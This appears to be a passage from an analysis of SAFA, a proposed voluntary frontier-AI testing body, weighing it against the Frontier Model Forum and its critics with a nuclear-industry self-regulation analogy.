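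SAFA is supposed to go further by taking part directly in testing and evaluation. The Forum's style of governance is less suitable for that role, because a company can ignore a technical report it dislikes but has much more to lose from failing a test. The founders should explain why they want a new body instead of giving the Forum a new board. One possible reason is that Meta is already a member of the Forum and could resist stricter rules from inside it.

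### The case for starting now, and the critics

The founders' best argument is that nobody else is about to act. In late October, according to *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026), Congress and the president were still "far from consensus" on the government's role. Baird wanted Congress to set up a bipartisan commission quickly, and wanted some measures, such as independent reviewers inside the companies, to start immediately. One of her precedents, the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, took about 20 months to report, which is long enough for frontier developers to release several generations of models.

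A voluntary body can also begin with a few companies and grow, as the Forum did. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, an Oxford paper, argues from the history of aviation and nuclear power that such schemes can use companies' expertise and money effectively to address new risks. American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, within a year of the accident at Three Mile Island, and its inspectors have examined their plants ever since.

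The nuclear example also shows the limits of private inspection on its own. For years the Institute privately criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The Institute then criticised the utility's leaders again, and this time the top executives left. Private inspectors seem to have had more influence once a public regulator had shown that it would act, and SAFA would have no such regulator behind it.

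Most of SAFA's critics object to company rules replacing public ones. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, criticised the laboratories' self-policing at a conference in Amsterdam, according to Stan. Steele (2026), writing for the Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, about what financial crises can teach AI regulators, accepted a narrow role for self-regulatory bodies but did not think they could replace public oversight. SAFA's plan includes the independent auditors that Bengio asked for in July, but there is no sign yet of the timetable he wanted for compulsory testing.

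In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI objected more directly to the companies' role. It wanted developers' knowledge to inform the rules, but argued that those who might gain from weak oversight cannot write rules that bind themselves. It also accused developers of retreating from safety commitments over the past year. SAFA plans to turn such commitments into standards, so a company could weaken its commitment shortly before SAFA made it a standard. SAFA could prevent that by starting from the strongest version each developer has published and requiring a public reason for any retreat.

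Li reported a more cynical view from someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum. In this person's view, companies and policymakers sometimes create a new organisation to answer public concern, and it may not solve the problem. Other voluntary schemes give this view some support. On 4 December, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies reported to have signed ten principles for responsible AI, which a British foundation drafted after a meeting with King Charles III (LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). Nvidia's signature suggests that companies wary of government rules will still sign voluntary ones, which makes SAFA easier to expand but gives little indication of how strict it will be.

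The critics have not shown that SAFA would delay a law, and the fact that Congress might act later does not make an untested model safer now. But the Forum was also supposed to fill the gap until government rules arrived, and more than three years later three of its founders are planning another stopgap. They could make this one more credible by writing its temporary status into the charter. The charter would require SAFA to accept any supervisor Congress creates, give that supervisor its tests and records, and end the founders' special rights within two years even if no law has passed.
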